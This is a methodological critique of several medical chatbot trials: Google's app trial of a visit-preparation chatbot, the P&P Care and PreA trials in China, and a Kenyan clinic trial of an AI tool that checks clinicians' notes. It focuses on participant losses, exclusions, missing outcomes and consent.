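The trial ran from 19 November 2025 to 15 May 2026 in the Google Health app, which was called the Fitbit app when the trial began. Participants were adults in the US who used the app in English on an Android phone, and they were not paid.

The app assigned people to three arms in a 1:2:2 ratio. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same screens, but the model's hidden instructions differed. In the control arm, its instructions were to respond as it normally would, keep to health topics, give no medical advice and maintain a summary that the participant could take to the appointment. The other two arms, called "standard" and "concise", used instructions with ten steps, which included asking what kind of doctor the person was seeing, explaining what would probably happen at the visit, and helping the person choose questions to ask. The concise instructions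 also set a target of under 70 words per reply.

Tan and colleagues print these instructions in full, which is more than CONSORT-AI's item on the algorithm version requires. The control arm also had a chatbot, so the trial measures what the extra instructions add rather than whether AI is better than no AI. For the main comparison, the researchers combined the two visit-preparation arms. The uneven ratio gave them more conversations with the new chatbots but left a small control arm, which limits how precisely they could measure a difference.

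The primary outcome was how participants rated the conversation straight afterwards, on five questions scored from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as positive. In the visit-preparation arms, 73.8% felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% in the control arm. The share of positive ratings was also 11 to 14 percentage points higher in the visit-preparation arms on the other four questions, which covered knowing what to ask, making the most of the visit, satisfaction with the tool and willingness to use it again.

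### From 5,960 people to 866 conversations

| Stage | Control | Visit preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | about 1,192 | about 4,768 | 5,960 |
| People who started | 321 | 1,335 | 1,656 |
| Conversations they had | 378 | 1,579 | 1,957 |
| Excluded: empty or not about health | 173 (45.8%) | 662 (41.9%) | 835 |
| Excluded: entered by another route | 58 (15.3%) | 145 (9.2%) | 203 |
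| Excluded: person not eligible | 6 (1.6%) | 47 (3.0%) | 53 |
| Conversations analysed | 141 (37.3%) | 725 (45.9%) | 866 |
| People analysed | 135 | 667 | 802 |
| Surveys straight after the conversation | 79 | 381 | 460 |
| Surveys at day 14 | 22 | 73 | 95 |

The figures for each arm in the first row assume that the 1:2:2 ratio held exactly. Each percentage is a share of all the conversations in that arm.

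Partway down, the participant flow switches from counting people to counting conversations. The reasons for exclusion apply to conversations, and one person could have one conversation excluded and another kept. The flow shows that 186 people who started in the control arm and 668 who started in the visit-preparation arms dropped out of the analysis, but not how many people each reason removed.

Tan and colleagues call this a modified intention-to-treat analysis, the label that Hopewell and colleagues advise against. But they follow the more important part of that advice by defining the group as people who had at least one substantive conversation about health with their assigned chatbot.

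### People who never opened the chat

The largest group lost was the 4,304 people (72%) who agreed to take part but never started. At the Boston clinic, 81% of those who agreed by phone went on to start a chat with AMIE, but they had an appointment within days and were getting $25 or $50, whereas joining the app trial took a few taps.

Some of the 4,304 may never have wanted help with an appointment. Fitbit (2025) presented the trial to users as a "lab" with two functions, a symptom interview and visit preparation, so people could have joined for the first or out of curiosity. Losses on this scale seem to be normal for the app. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports another unpaid study in the app, in which Google researchers enrolled 40,000 people to test a chatbot that asks about symptoms. Only 13,917 (35%) completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those could be matched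 to a diagnosis from a health professional. The abstract gives 13,917 as the number randomised.

Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues (2002) argue in *Post-randomisation exclusions* that researchers may exclude people who never received the treatment, as long as the assigned arm could not have influenced whether they received it. They give the example of a trial of filtered blood in which 36% of the patients turned out not to need a transfusion. There was no reason for the assigned arm to affect who needed blood, so excluding these patients did not bias the comparison.

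The Google trial mostly meets this condition. Google's help page told users that they would get a randomly assigned set of instructions, but users could not see which set they had. Both arms had a chatbot, unlike in the invented chatbot trial, so the researchers could identify non-starters in each. The starting rates also look similar. If the arm made no difference to starting, about 20% of starters should be in the control arm. The actual share was 19.4%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

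The assigned arm may have influenced who started preparing for a visit. The copy of the registry record on Syfrah describes arms that differ in both the visit-preparation model and an "urgency" model, which presumably belongs to the symptom interview. Someone who tried the symptom interview first might therefore have used an arm-specific AI before deciding whether to prepare for a visit. Similar starting rates suggest that this had little effect on how many people started, but they can't show whether the same kinds of people started in each arm.

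Fergusson and colleagues recommend two checks: analysing everyone randomised and describing the people left out. Tan and colleagues report the age and sex of the people they analysed, taken mostly from app profiles. They could probably have compared these details with the profiles of people who never started.

The app trial could also have avoided the problem by randomising people later. Fergusson and colleagues describe the blood trial as randomising patients too early, before surgery instead of when the surgeons asked for blood. An app can assign the arm when someone opens the visit-preparation chat. If this one had, the 4,304 would never have entered the trial.

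### Conversations dropped for their content

Once people start typing, their trial arm affects them, because the chatbot's replies shape what they write next. This makes it riskier to exclude conversations based on their content.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good at preparing people for a doctor's visit, and 100 people start with each. In each group, 50 people have an appointment in mind, and 70% of them will feel prepared. The other 50 type "hello", and 30% of them would feel prepared after discussing their health. The first chatbot replies "How can I help?", and 10 of these 50 go on to discuss their health. The second asks which doctor they are seeing, and 20 do. If the researchers analyse only the health conversations, 38 of 60 people (63%) feel prepared with the first chatbot and 41 of 70 (59%) with the second, which looks worse because it got more of the people who typed "hello"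 to discuss their health.

In the Google trial, 50% of the people who started in the visit-preparation arms reached the analysis, compared with 42% in the control arm. If the true rates were the same, a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time. By the logic of the example, the exclusions may have made the visit-preparation chatbots look slightly worse than they were, but the direction is uncertain because nobody knows what the excluded people thought.

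Most of the excluded conversations were empty or not about health, but the arms differed by only 4 percentage points on these, which could easily be chance. The clearest difference is in conversations "entered by another route", which were 15.3% of the control arm's total and 9.2% of the visit-preparation arms'. Tan and colleagues don't describe this route, but it may have been the symptom interview. *Fitbit's next feature could help you conquer pre-doctor visit anxiety* (Android Authority, 2025) reported that the app's code, before the launch, included a message for carrying the transcript of a symptom interview into visit preparation. If that was the route, the researchers had a sensible reason to exclude these conversations, since the person had already told another AI about the problem. But the choice to carry on from the interview could depend on the arm, so a fair comparison would also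 need results that include these conversations.

The people left in the analysis also seem to differ between the arms. In the visit-preparation arms, 35.2% of conversations concerned a specialist appointment and 12.0% a new problem seen in primary care, compared with 22.7% and 22.0% in the control arm. Randomisation should rarely produce gaps this large.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured visit type. They had a language model identify it from each conversation, with instructions to infer it from context if the person hadn't stated it, for example by treating a new rash as a primary care visit. The standard chatbot was told to open by asking which type of doctor the person was seeing, and the control chatbot wasn't. A visit to a dermatologist for a rash might therefore be recorded as a specialist visit in the standard arm and a primary care visit in the control arm.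 When Tan and colleagues adjusted for visit type and other factors in a further analysis, the gains in feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction remained statistically significant, but the other two didn't.

### Using a language model to find ineligible people

The trial excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or a pregnancy. Participants certified that they were eligible, but some later discussed these subjects. After collecting the data, the researchers used a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to find these conversations.

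The model was instructed to flag a conversation only if the complaint was the participant's own, was a main reason for the appointment and was clearly related to one of the excluded conditions. If in doubt, it was to leave the conversation in. The study's principal investigator then read each flagged conversation before excluding it. This protects against wrongful exclusions, but any conversations the model missed stayed in the analysis.

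Fergusson and colleagues accept removing people who were randomised by mistake, provided that an independent committee reviews every patient without knowing the arm or the outcome, using only information about the patient's condition before randomisation. The analysis plan for the *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial* sets similar conditions and also requires that the person did not receive the assigned treatment.

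The Google filter doesn't meet those terms. It relied on people's conversations with their assigned chatbot, so they had already received the treatment, and a chatbot that asks more questions may reveal more pregnancies and mental health problems. Some of the people may also have been eligible when they joined. Time could pass between consent and use, as Tan and colleagues point out, so someone who enrolled in November might be pregnant by February.

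The filter probably had little effect on the result. Of the conversations left after the other exclusions, it removed 6 of 147 (4.1%) in the control arm and 47 of 772 (6.1%) in the visit-preparation arms, and that difference could be due to chance. Even if all 53 people had answered the survey, and the 47 had felt unprepared and the 6 prepared, the share of respondents who felt prepared would still be about 6 points higher in the visit-preparation arms.

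### The 406 missing surveys

Of the 866 conversations in the analysis, 406 have no survey, including 344 in the visit-preparation arms (47% of the conversations there) and 62 in the control arm (44%). Among those who answered, 281 of 381 in the visit-preparation arms felt prepared (73.8%), compared with 45 of 79 in the control arm (57.0%). The difference of 16.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 29 points, which accounts for chance but not for the missing answers.

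| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Control | Visit preparation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as published | 57.0% | 73.8% | +17 |
| Nobody felt prepared | 31.9% | 38.8% | +7 |
| Everybody felt prepared | 75.9% | 86.2% | +10 |
| In both arms, 57% felt prepared | 57.0% | 65.8% | +9 |
| Worst case for visit preparation | 75.9% | 38.8% | −37 |
| Best case for visit preparation | 31.9% | 86.2% | +54 |

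The worst-case bounds, from −37 to +54, are too wide to show whether visit preparation helped, so the tipping point is more useful. If the control users who did not answer felt prepared as often as those who did, the control arm's rate stays at 57.0%. The visit-preparation arms would match it if 413 of their 725 users felt prepared, and 281 already reported that they did. The gain would therefore disappear if 132 of the 344 users in those arms who did not answer felt prepared, which is about 38%, or roughly half the rate among those who answered.

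Whether 38% is believable depends on why people didn't answer. Google's help page told users that they could take the survey after completing the flow. Tan and colleagues count a conversation as complete if it covered all the goals that the person had chosen at the start, and 500 of the 866 did. If only those 500 users saw the survey, 95% of them answered in the control arm and 91% in the visit-preparation arms, and most of the missing surveys belong to people who left early. (The app may have offered the survey to some people who ended the chat early, so this is only a guess.)

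Dropouts could easily have felt prepared less than 38% of the time, but that would apply to the control arm too, which changes the tipping point. If 30% of control dropouts felt prepared, the gain would vanish only if the rate among visit-preparation dropouts was about 13%. If the rate among dropouts was the same in both arms, the visit-preparation arms would stay ahead by 7 to 10 points, whatever that rate was. The gain would therefore disappear only if people who dropped out after using the new chatbots felt clearly less prepared than those who dropped out after using the control chatbot.

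This suggests that the gain among people who had a health conversation is real but smaller than published, though that isn't certain. If none of the people with missing surveys felt prepared, the lead falls to 7 points and is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13). Tan and colleagues do not discuss the missing surveys in their limitations, which cover unfinished conversations, the day-14 survey and the kind of people who took part.

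### Counting each person once

The 866 conversations came from 802 people, but the main statistical tests treat every conversation as independent, which makes the results look a little more precise than they are. Counting repeat conversations could also favour a chatbot that people like, since satisfied users come back and rate it again.

Tan and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with each person's first eligible conversation. The share who felt prepared was 74.2% (267 of 360) in the visit-preparation arms and 56.4% (44 of 78) in the control arm. Both figures were almost the same as before. Before the exclusions, people in both arms averaged 1.18 conversations, so the new chatbots don't seem to have drawn people back more often.

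Of everyone randomised to the visit-preparation arms, about 5.6% (267 of roughly 4,768) had an eligible conversation and then reported feeling prepared, compared with 3.7% (44 of roughly 1,192) in the control arm. Counting everyone else as unprepared is harsh, because many had no appointment to prepare for, and the excluded conversations still affect the result. But a company that plans to offer the tool to all its users would be closer to the truth if it expected about 19 more prepared people per 1,000 sign-ups, rather than 170.

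### Doctors reviewed only finished conversations

For the secondary outcome, three primary care doctors who didn't know the study's design rated 272 conversations. They rated 67.2% of those in the visit-preparation arms as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% in the control arm. Safety ratings were high in both groups, at 93.7% and 96.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

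The researchers drew these conversations only from the 500 that were complete. The doctors saw all 83 complete control conversations and 189 of the 417 from the visit-preparation arms. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that using only complete conversations could make the chatbots look better than they are, because people may have left when a chatbot repeated itself or ignored their concerns. They add that about 42% of conversations were unfinished in both arms, which makes it less likely that the comparison is wrong. But people could still have left the control chatbot because they got too little guidance, while others left the ten-step chatbots because they were tired of questions.

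It is also unclear how the researchers decided that a conversation was complete. Every chatbot had to mark its summary as complete or in progress. The visit-preparation chatbots were to mark it complete when they had covered all the person's goals, and the control chatbot when the summary was final. If the researchers relied on these marks, "complete" meant something different for the control chatbot than for the others.

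Unfinished conversations can hardly be comprehensive, so it is reasonable to count them all as not comprehensive. The rates are then about 39% for visit preparation and 30% for control, and the difference falls from 17 percentage points to 9.

Safety can't be handled in the same way, since people might have left a conversation unfinished because the chatbot said something alarming or for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call. But the transcripts of the 366 unfinished conversations exist, unlike the missing surveys, so the doctors could have rated a sample of them. The doctors also didn't rate the 53 conversations that the researchers excluded for involving pregnancy, sexual health or mental health. A public version of the tool would get such questions, and mistakes in answering them could be serious.

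Patients' ratings can't fill this gap. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversation. In five conversations, all from the concise version, the doctors gave top marks for usefulness but lower marks for safety or appropriateness.

### Two weeks later

The trial has little evidence on whether feeling prepared helped people at the appointment. The app sent a second survey after 14 days, and 95 people answered, or one for every nine conversations. Of these, 59 had seen a doctor by then, 46 from the visit-preparation arms and 13 from the control arm. In the visit-preparation arms, 78.3% said the appointment had matched what the chatbot led them to expect, compared with 69.2% in the control arm. With so few people, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 28 points in either direction. The shares who had raised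 the topics they prepared were nearly identical, at 71.7% and 69.2%.

Tan and colleagues list the low follow-up as a limitation and suggest asking participants' doctors for feedback in future studies. Better timing might also help, because a third of the conversations were about specialist appointments, which can be weeks away, and a survey at day 14 will miss many of them. According to Android Authority, the app's code let users enter the date of their appointment. If so, the researchers could have sent the survey a day or two later.

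The participants may not represent patients in general either. Tan and colleagues think Android users who had the app and volunteered for a study were probably more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than most patients. The trial did not collect data on education, income, first language, race or insurance, so nobody can check this.

### Registration five months after the start

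The registry record on Syfrah gives the start date as 21 November 2025, two days later than the date in the paper. Google first submitted the record on 13 April 2026, nearly five months into the trial and about a month before the paper's data end.

Registering a trial before it starts stops researchers from choosing outcomes or exclusions after they have seen the results. The registered primary outcome here is participants' own assessment of the experience, "such as satisfaction", which would fit any of the five survey questions. The vagueness matters little because all five favoured the visit-preparation arms. The missing exclusion rules are a bigger concern. The record lists who could join, but has no rule for dropping non-health conversations or those entered by another route, and these exclusions removed more than half of all conversations.

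The record also gives a target of 40,000 participants and an expected end date of 30 November 2026 for the primary outcome. The paper includes only 5,960 people, up to mid-May, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why. If recruitment continued after that, the later participants would allow a cleaner test, as long as the researchers set the exclusion rules before looking at the new results.

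## Two Chinese chatbot trials with small losses: P&P Care and PreA

Two chatbot trials in China, published on the same day in January 2026 by overlapping teams, each lost 3% to 4% of their participants, whereas Google's app trial lost most of its participants before they typed anything. In both Chinese trials, staff recruited people directly, participants used the chatbot in a single session, and the researchers collected most outcomes immediately afterwards.

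P&P Care (Population Medicine and Public Health) is a chatbot for places with few doctors. It asks about a person's health and suggests possible diagnoses and tests. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it in towns and villages across 11 provinces. PreA ("pre-assessment") interviews patients waiting to see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the specialist to read before the consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it at two hospitals in western China.

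| Trial and arm | Randomised | Analysed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P&P Care, with lessons | 1,096 | 1,060 | 36 (3.3%) |
| P&P Care, without lessons | 1,106 | 1,053 | 53 (4.8%) |
| PreA, used alone | 712 | 691 | 21 (2.9%) |
| PreA, with staff help | 713 | 689 | 24 (3.4%) |
| No chatbot | 713 | 689 | 24 (3.4%) |

Both abstracts give the number analysed (2,113 and 2,069) as the number randomised, which makes it look as though nobody left. The trials actually randomised 2,202 and 2,138 participants.

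### Who left the P&P Care trial

In March 2025, local teams assessed 2,426 people for the P&P Care trial, and 224 opted out or were excluded. After randomisation, another 58 opted out for personal reasons and 31 quit because of network disruptions. These 89 people were 4.0% of those randomised.

Every participant was supposed to have one consultation with the chatbot. One arm first got short video lessons on using it, including how to start and end a conversation. Trained assessors later read the transcripts and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

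Fewer people left the arm with lessons, though a gap of that size would appear by chance about 7% of the time. So few people were missing that the gap hardly affects the result. If scores run from 1 to 5, and everyone missing from the lessons arm had scored 1 while everyone missing from the other arm had scored 5, the lessons arm would still lead, by 0.42 instead of 0.61.

Few participants were lost, but Li and colleagues could not monitor who watched the lessons, so the 1,060 people analysed in that arm may include some who watched none.

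### Lost connections in towns and villages

Network failure was a much bigger problem in a pilot study before the trial, when only 4 of 10 people in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing finished their consultation. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the team's account of the project, attributes this to slow and unstable internet connections.

The engineers then made the chatbot give shorter replies on slow connections, wait longer before timing out, send text first and keep some functions available offline. They tested the new version on a simulated connection that lost 60% of data packets and had a 20% chance of dropping out every ten seconds. The completion rate was 98.4%. In the trial itself, 31 people (1.4% of those randomised) quit because of the network.

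Network losses were 1.03% among urban participants and 1.66% among rural ones (p = 0.30). Connection failures were rare in both groups, which is good news after the pilot, but the groups may not have fared equally. The margin of error on the difference runs from a rural rate about 0.3 points lower than the urban one to a rate 1.6 points higher, which would be more than double the urban rate. The rural group also mixes well-connected villages with mountain areas like those in the pilot, so the average could hide a serious problem in a few places.

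A bigger concern is that the comparison covers only 31 of the 89 losses. The percentages fit 9 losses among about 874 urban participants and 22 among about 1,328 rural ones, counts that add up to the right totals and reproduce the p-value. The final analysis has 864 urban and 1,249 rural participants, so the trial lost about 10 urban participants (1%) and about 79 rural ones (6%) in all. Rounding could shift these counts by about five people, too few to close the gap between urban and rural losses.

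Nearly all of the 58 people who left for "personal reasons" must therefore have been rural. Some may have had trouble with the chatbot or the connection but given a vaguer reason, and others may have been busy. A fairness check that considers only network failures misses these dropouts. Rural participants who stayed also gained less from the lessons than urban participants (0.53 points compared with 0.73).

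The chatbot's voice interface covers more than 200 Chinese dialects, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well for some rural and ethnic minority speakers. They report that recruitment scripts adapted to local culture reduced "voice interface attrition" to 9.3%. That figure represents 21 of the 224 people lost before randomisation, or 0.9% of the 2,426 people assessed.

### When every arm uses the chatbot

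Li and colleagues wanted an ordinary-care arm but could not arrange one. There were too few primary care doctors, and those available were reluctant to have their routine work recorded because of privacy concerns and the extra workload.

When everyone gets the chatbot, departures by people who dislike chatbots should not make the arms unequal, because such people are equally likely to be in either arm. Both arms also produce transcripts that assessors can score in the same way. Tan and colleagues used the same kind of design in Google's app trial.

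When both arms use a chatbot, the participant flow can't show whether people are more likely to quit an AI than ordinary care. Suppose 4% of people would quit any chatbot but only 1% would quit ordinary care. A trial with two chatbot arms would lose 4% from each, and the losses would look balanced. Only a trial with an ordinary-care arm would show the 3-point difference. P&P Care's entry rules also make dislike of chatbots harder to detect, because the teams sought out and admitted only people who needed a health consultation or were willing to have one with an AI.

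As a substitute for a control arm, Li and colleagues collected 110 recorded conversations from clinics and another 110 from a telemedicine website. Doctors rated the quality of diagnosis at 4.13 out of 5 for the chatbot with lessons, 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. The patients in these groups were not randomised, and the clinic recordings came from patients and doctors who had agreed to be recorded. Li and colleagues think these volunteers probably provided better care than average, so the comparison understates the chatbot's lead. But clinicians examined the patient in 39% of the clinic visits, and ratings based on conversation can't fully reflect those examinations.

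### Whether staff help kept people in the PreA trial

The PreA trial did have an arm without a chatbot. Researchers assessed 2,332 people, of whom 194 opted out or were excluded, and randomised the other 2,138 to use PreA alone, use it with help from a medical assistant, or see the specialist as usual.

The two chatbot arms together lost 45 of 1,425 people (3.2%), and the arm without a chatbot lost 24 of 713 (3.4%), so there is no sign that being given the chatbot made people leave the study. But anyone strongly opposed to it could have declined before randomisation, and those who accepted had little reason to leave because they would see the specialist either way.

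Staff help did not visibly reduce losses. The arm with help lost 24 people and the arm that used PreA alone lost 21, a difference of 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Because so few people left the PreA-only arm, there were few losses for staff help to prevent.

The number analysed does not show how many people finished the chat, but few can have stopped very early. People using PreA alone averaged 9.1 turns of conversation (standard deviation 1.4), within the designers' target of 8 to 10. Those who also had staff help averaged 9.05 turns, and the average time spent was about 3.5 minutes in both arms.

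Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can work on its own. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) calls this a credible demonstration but recommends that early users keep clinicians in charge. The finding applies only to the help that one arm went without, which was guidance from the assistant, an explanation that PreA looked like WeChat (the messaging app many Chinese patients already use for hospital bookings) and an offer of technical support. A researcher had still just explained the study to people in that arm and answered their questions.

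The trial also left out many of the people who would have needed help most, because participants had to be able to communicate by mobile phone and fill in the questionnaires. If an adult had no mobile device, or the patient was a child, the researchers approached a care partner instead. Care partners made up 449 of the 2,069 people analysed (22%), so the trial provides little evidence on whether patients who struggle with phones could use PreA by themselves.

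### Why so few people left

The PreA researchers approached patients in hospital waiting rooms, where the average wait was about 34 minutes. The chat took less than four minutes, and patients did not have to remember to open an app at home or come back another day.

The researchers also collected the outcomes right away. In the PreA trial, consultation length, one of the main outcomes, came from the chatbot platform and hospital records, and patients answered the questionnaire after seeing the specialist. In the P&P Care trial, the main outcome came from the conversation itself, so everyone who finished the conversation had provided it.

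Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those without it. The missing patients could not plausibly explain this difference. If those missing from the control arm were like the rest of that arm, the 21 missing from the PreA arm would have needed consultations averaging 46 minutes to eliminate it.

When people get a link instead of a personal approach, far fewer use the chatbot. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at another Chinese hospital that randomised patients' access to a chatbot before outpatient visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. Patients received the link with their appointment confirmation, according to the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025). In SCALE-UP II, a trial of a chatbot for ordering home COVID-19 tests, 309 of the 1,051 patients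 allocated to the chatbot (29%) opened it, according to *Engagement with a Chatbot-based Intervention for the delivery of mailed at-home COVID-19 Testing*. Only 170 (16%) completed an order. The starting rate in Google's app trial was similar, at 28%.

These trials differ in more than how staff approached people, so we can't tell from them what kept losses low in P&P Care and PreA. PreA tested one possible cause, staff help, and found no effect. Both of its chatbot arms had the waiting room, the short session and the researcher who explained the study, so it couldn't test whether those mattered.

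### What the design gave up

The P&P Care and PreA trials measure what happens when staff bring people to a chatbot. They can't show how many people would use it without staff involvement, and the chatbot's effect on a health system depends largely on that number. PreA shortened consultations by 1.27 minutes. If a hospital only sent patients a link, and the 17% who used it benefited equally, the average consultation across all patients would be about 13 seconds shorter.

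Chen and colleagues show that a trial can let people ignore the chatbot without losing their outcomes. They took prescriptions and tests from hospital records, which also cover the patients who never used the chatbot. An intention-to-treat analysis found that offering it reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. To estimate the effect on those who actually used it, they in effect divided this by the share who did:

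4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

This assumes that an unused link changes nothing. The result also applies only to the kind of people who choose to use the chatbot, who at this hospital were more often young, male, employed or visiting for the first time. Tao and colleagues could have added a similar arm that received only a link to PreA, and compared its consultation times using the same hospital records.

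A single-session trial also misses later events. Basu points out that the PreA trial did not measure repeat visits, harm or whether diagnoses were correct. He adds that specialists saved time partly by passing work to patients. Patients who used PreA alone spent 3.51 minutes with it and 3.14 with the specialist, or 6.65 minutes in total, compared with 4.41 for those who only saw the specialist. The extra time may not bother someone with half an hour to wait, but it might matter to a patient who has to use PreA at home.

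### Consent, reasons and missing outcomes

Both teams obtained informed consent before randomisation. They told participants that the study was exploratory and that the chatbot's advice was not a definitive basis for treatment. The methods sections mention anonymising and encrypting the data, but not what happened to the data of people who opted out after randomisation.

The accounts of why people left are vague. The text of the PreA paper describes its 69 losses after randomisation as people who opted out or whom the researchers removed "for various reasons". Its 194 earlier losses also combine refusals and exclusions, and refusing to sign the consent form was an exclusion criterion. The refusal rate among people assessed was therefore at most 8.3% in PreA, and at most 9.2% in P&P Care. These limits don't cover anyone who turned recruiters away before being assessed. P&P Care's separate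 count of losses from network problems is more useful, because engineers can use it to see what to fix.

Neither paper's statistical methods section gives a rule for handling participants with missing outcomes. In the PreA trial, the timing and questionnaire results cover the same 691, 689 and 689 people, which suggests that the researchers excluded anyone without complete results. This makes little difference when only 3% are missing, but readers should not have to infer the rule.

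Missing data matter much more in one of PreA's secondary analyses, where experts compared the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes on a sample of 576 patients. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In most of the others, the specialist had written nothing to compare. Agreement was therefore at least 92% where there was a note.

The experts also rated the quality of both documents, including the blank notes. For history-taking, PreA's reports averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the specialists' notes averaged 2.93. If about three in ten notes were blank and each got the lowest score of 1, the notes that specialists wrote would have averaged about 3.8, and PreA's lead would be about half as large.

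## Consent inside routine care: a Kenyan clinic trial and a Swedish screening trial

Clinicians use many medical AI tools without the patient noticing, so researchers have to decide whom to ask for consent. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, they asked the clinicians and then each patient for written consent. In a Swedish breast screening trial, they used opt-out consent, telling women about the study and including everyone who did not object. The Swedish researchers analysed 99.8% of the women who came for screening, and the Kenyan researchers analysed 86% of the eligible patients.

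### An AI that checks the clinician's notes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It returns advice and a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer can ignore. Patients never see the screen.

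The researchers randomised officers instead of patients, because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the AI from one patient to the next. They assigned 52 officers to the AI and 51 to the same record system with the AI switched off. In this cluster-randomised trial, each officer's patients form a cluster.

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than in an ordinary trial. The CONSORT extension for cluster trials, *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, 2012), gives the factor by which the sample has to grow:

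design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* measures how alike the results of one officer's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a *ρ* of only 0.006. Their target of 9,000 patients would therefore give about the same statistical power as 6,000 in a trial that randomises individuals.

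### How recruiting after allocation can bias a trial

In an ordinary trial, people agree to take part before anyone knows their arm, but in a cluster trial the clinician's arm is often fixed first. Campbell and colleagues point out that researchers can then ask patients to consent only to the treatment already assigned to their cluster and to the follow-up, not to being randomised. Patients who know the arm may refuse because of it, and recruiters who know it may invite patients selectively.

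Suppose an AI has no effect. The officers in each arm have 1,000 eligible patients, 800 mildly ill and 200 severely ill. In both arms, 10% of the mildly ill and 40% of the severely ill get worse. Now suppose recruiters mention the AI to patients in the AI arm, and half of the severely ill patients there refuse to join.

| Who refuses | Got worse, AI arm | Got worse, control arm | Difference in points |
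|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 0 |
| 100 severely ill patients in the AI arm | 120 of 900 (13.3%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | −2.7 |
| The same, and 100 mildly ill patients in the control arm | 120 of 900 (13.3%) | 150 of 900 (16.7%) | −3.3 |

The useless AI now seems to prevent harm. An intention-to-treat analysis doesn't correct this, because the people who refused were never in the trial. A flow diagram that starts with enrolled patients would show no losses. In the last row, the arms have equal numbers of refusals, but the false benefit is larger because different kinds of people refused in each arm.

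A report should state how many patients in each arm were eligible, how many were approached, how many refused and how many enrolled, so that readers can judge the risk. It should also describe the people who refused, if the researchers are allowed to record anything about them. Patients whom a recruiter never approached matter as much as those who refused and are easier to overlook. Researchers can prevent the problem by making sure recruiters don't know which arm each officer is in, or by recruiting patients before anyone decides which officer will see them.

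### What the Kenyan flow diagram shows

Research assistants at the clinics checked whether patients were eligible, invited them and obtained written consent before the consultation. The flow diagram in Agweyu and colleagues has these numbers:

| Stage | AI arm | Control arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | not split | not split | 17,626 |
| Eligible | not split | not split | 10,913 |
| Refused consent | not split | not split | 322 |
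| Consented | not split | not split | 10,591 |
| Excluded for protocol deviations | not split | not split | 889 |
| Seen by the arm's officers | 4,888 | 4,814 | 9,702 |
| Withdrew | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 | 90 |
| Excluded: seen by several officers in the same arm | 130 | 124 | 254 |
| Analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 | 9,347 |

Only 3% of eligible patients refused. The true figure may be a little higher, because the 6,713 people counted as ineligible included those who were unwilling to be contacted for follow-up.

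Agweyu and colleagues don't split the refusals by arm, so readers can't check for the bias in the example. They write that the patients and the staff who did the follow-up calls did not know the arm, but they don't say this about the recruiters. Of the 889 patients excluded for protocol deviations, 570 had consented and then seen an officer who wasn't in the trial, so recruiters must often have approached patients before it was settled who would see them. If they always did, they couldn't have picked patients by arm, and one sentence in the paper could have established this.

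The other evidence is also reassuring. Officers in both arms saw about 94 enrolled patients each, and the patients were similar in age, sex and diagnosis. Even if refusals had been unevenly split between the arms, the effect would have been limited. If all 322 had come from the control arm, and 5% of those patients would have had a bad outcome, including them would raise that arm's rate of bad outcomes from 2.0% to 2.2%. However, the difference between the arms was no bigger than this 0.2-point rise.

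### What the cluster extension asks for

The Kenyan trial's flow diagram shows patients' refusals in a single box above the split into arms, as an ordinary trial's would, although officers were assigned to arms regardless of which patients agreed. Agweyu and colleagues, who include CONSORT-AI's first author, Xiaoxuan Liu, followed both CONSORT-AI and the CONSORT extension for cluster trials.

Under the cluster extension, authors report for each arm the number of clusters assigned, treated and analysed, and the losses and exclusions among both the clusters and their members. A patient who refuses after their clinician has been assigned to an arm should arguably be counted in that arm. Item 10c covers whom the researchers asked for consent (representatives of the cluster, its members or both) and whether they asked before or after randomisation.

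Trial reports often leave out details of consent and refusal. Hopewell and colleagues' 2011 review of flow diagrams found 16 cluster trials with a diagram. Thirteen gave the number of clusters randomised, but only two gave the number of patients who declined. *The quality of reporting in cluster randomised crossover trials* covers trials in which each cluster gets both treatments in turn. Researchers sought individual consent in 30 of these trials, but only 16 reports made clear whether they did so before or after randomisation.

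### Clinicians as participants

The officers were also participants and gave written consent before they enrolled. They had good reason to want a say, because the trial changed how they worked and a panel of six family physicians judged some of their decisions, often harshly. Three of the paper's authors work for Penda Health, so officers might have felt that their employer was asking them to join.

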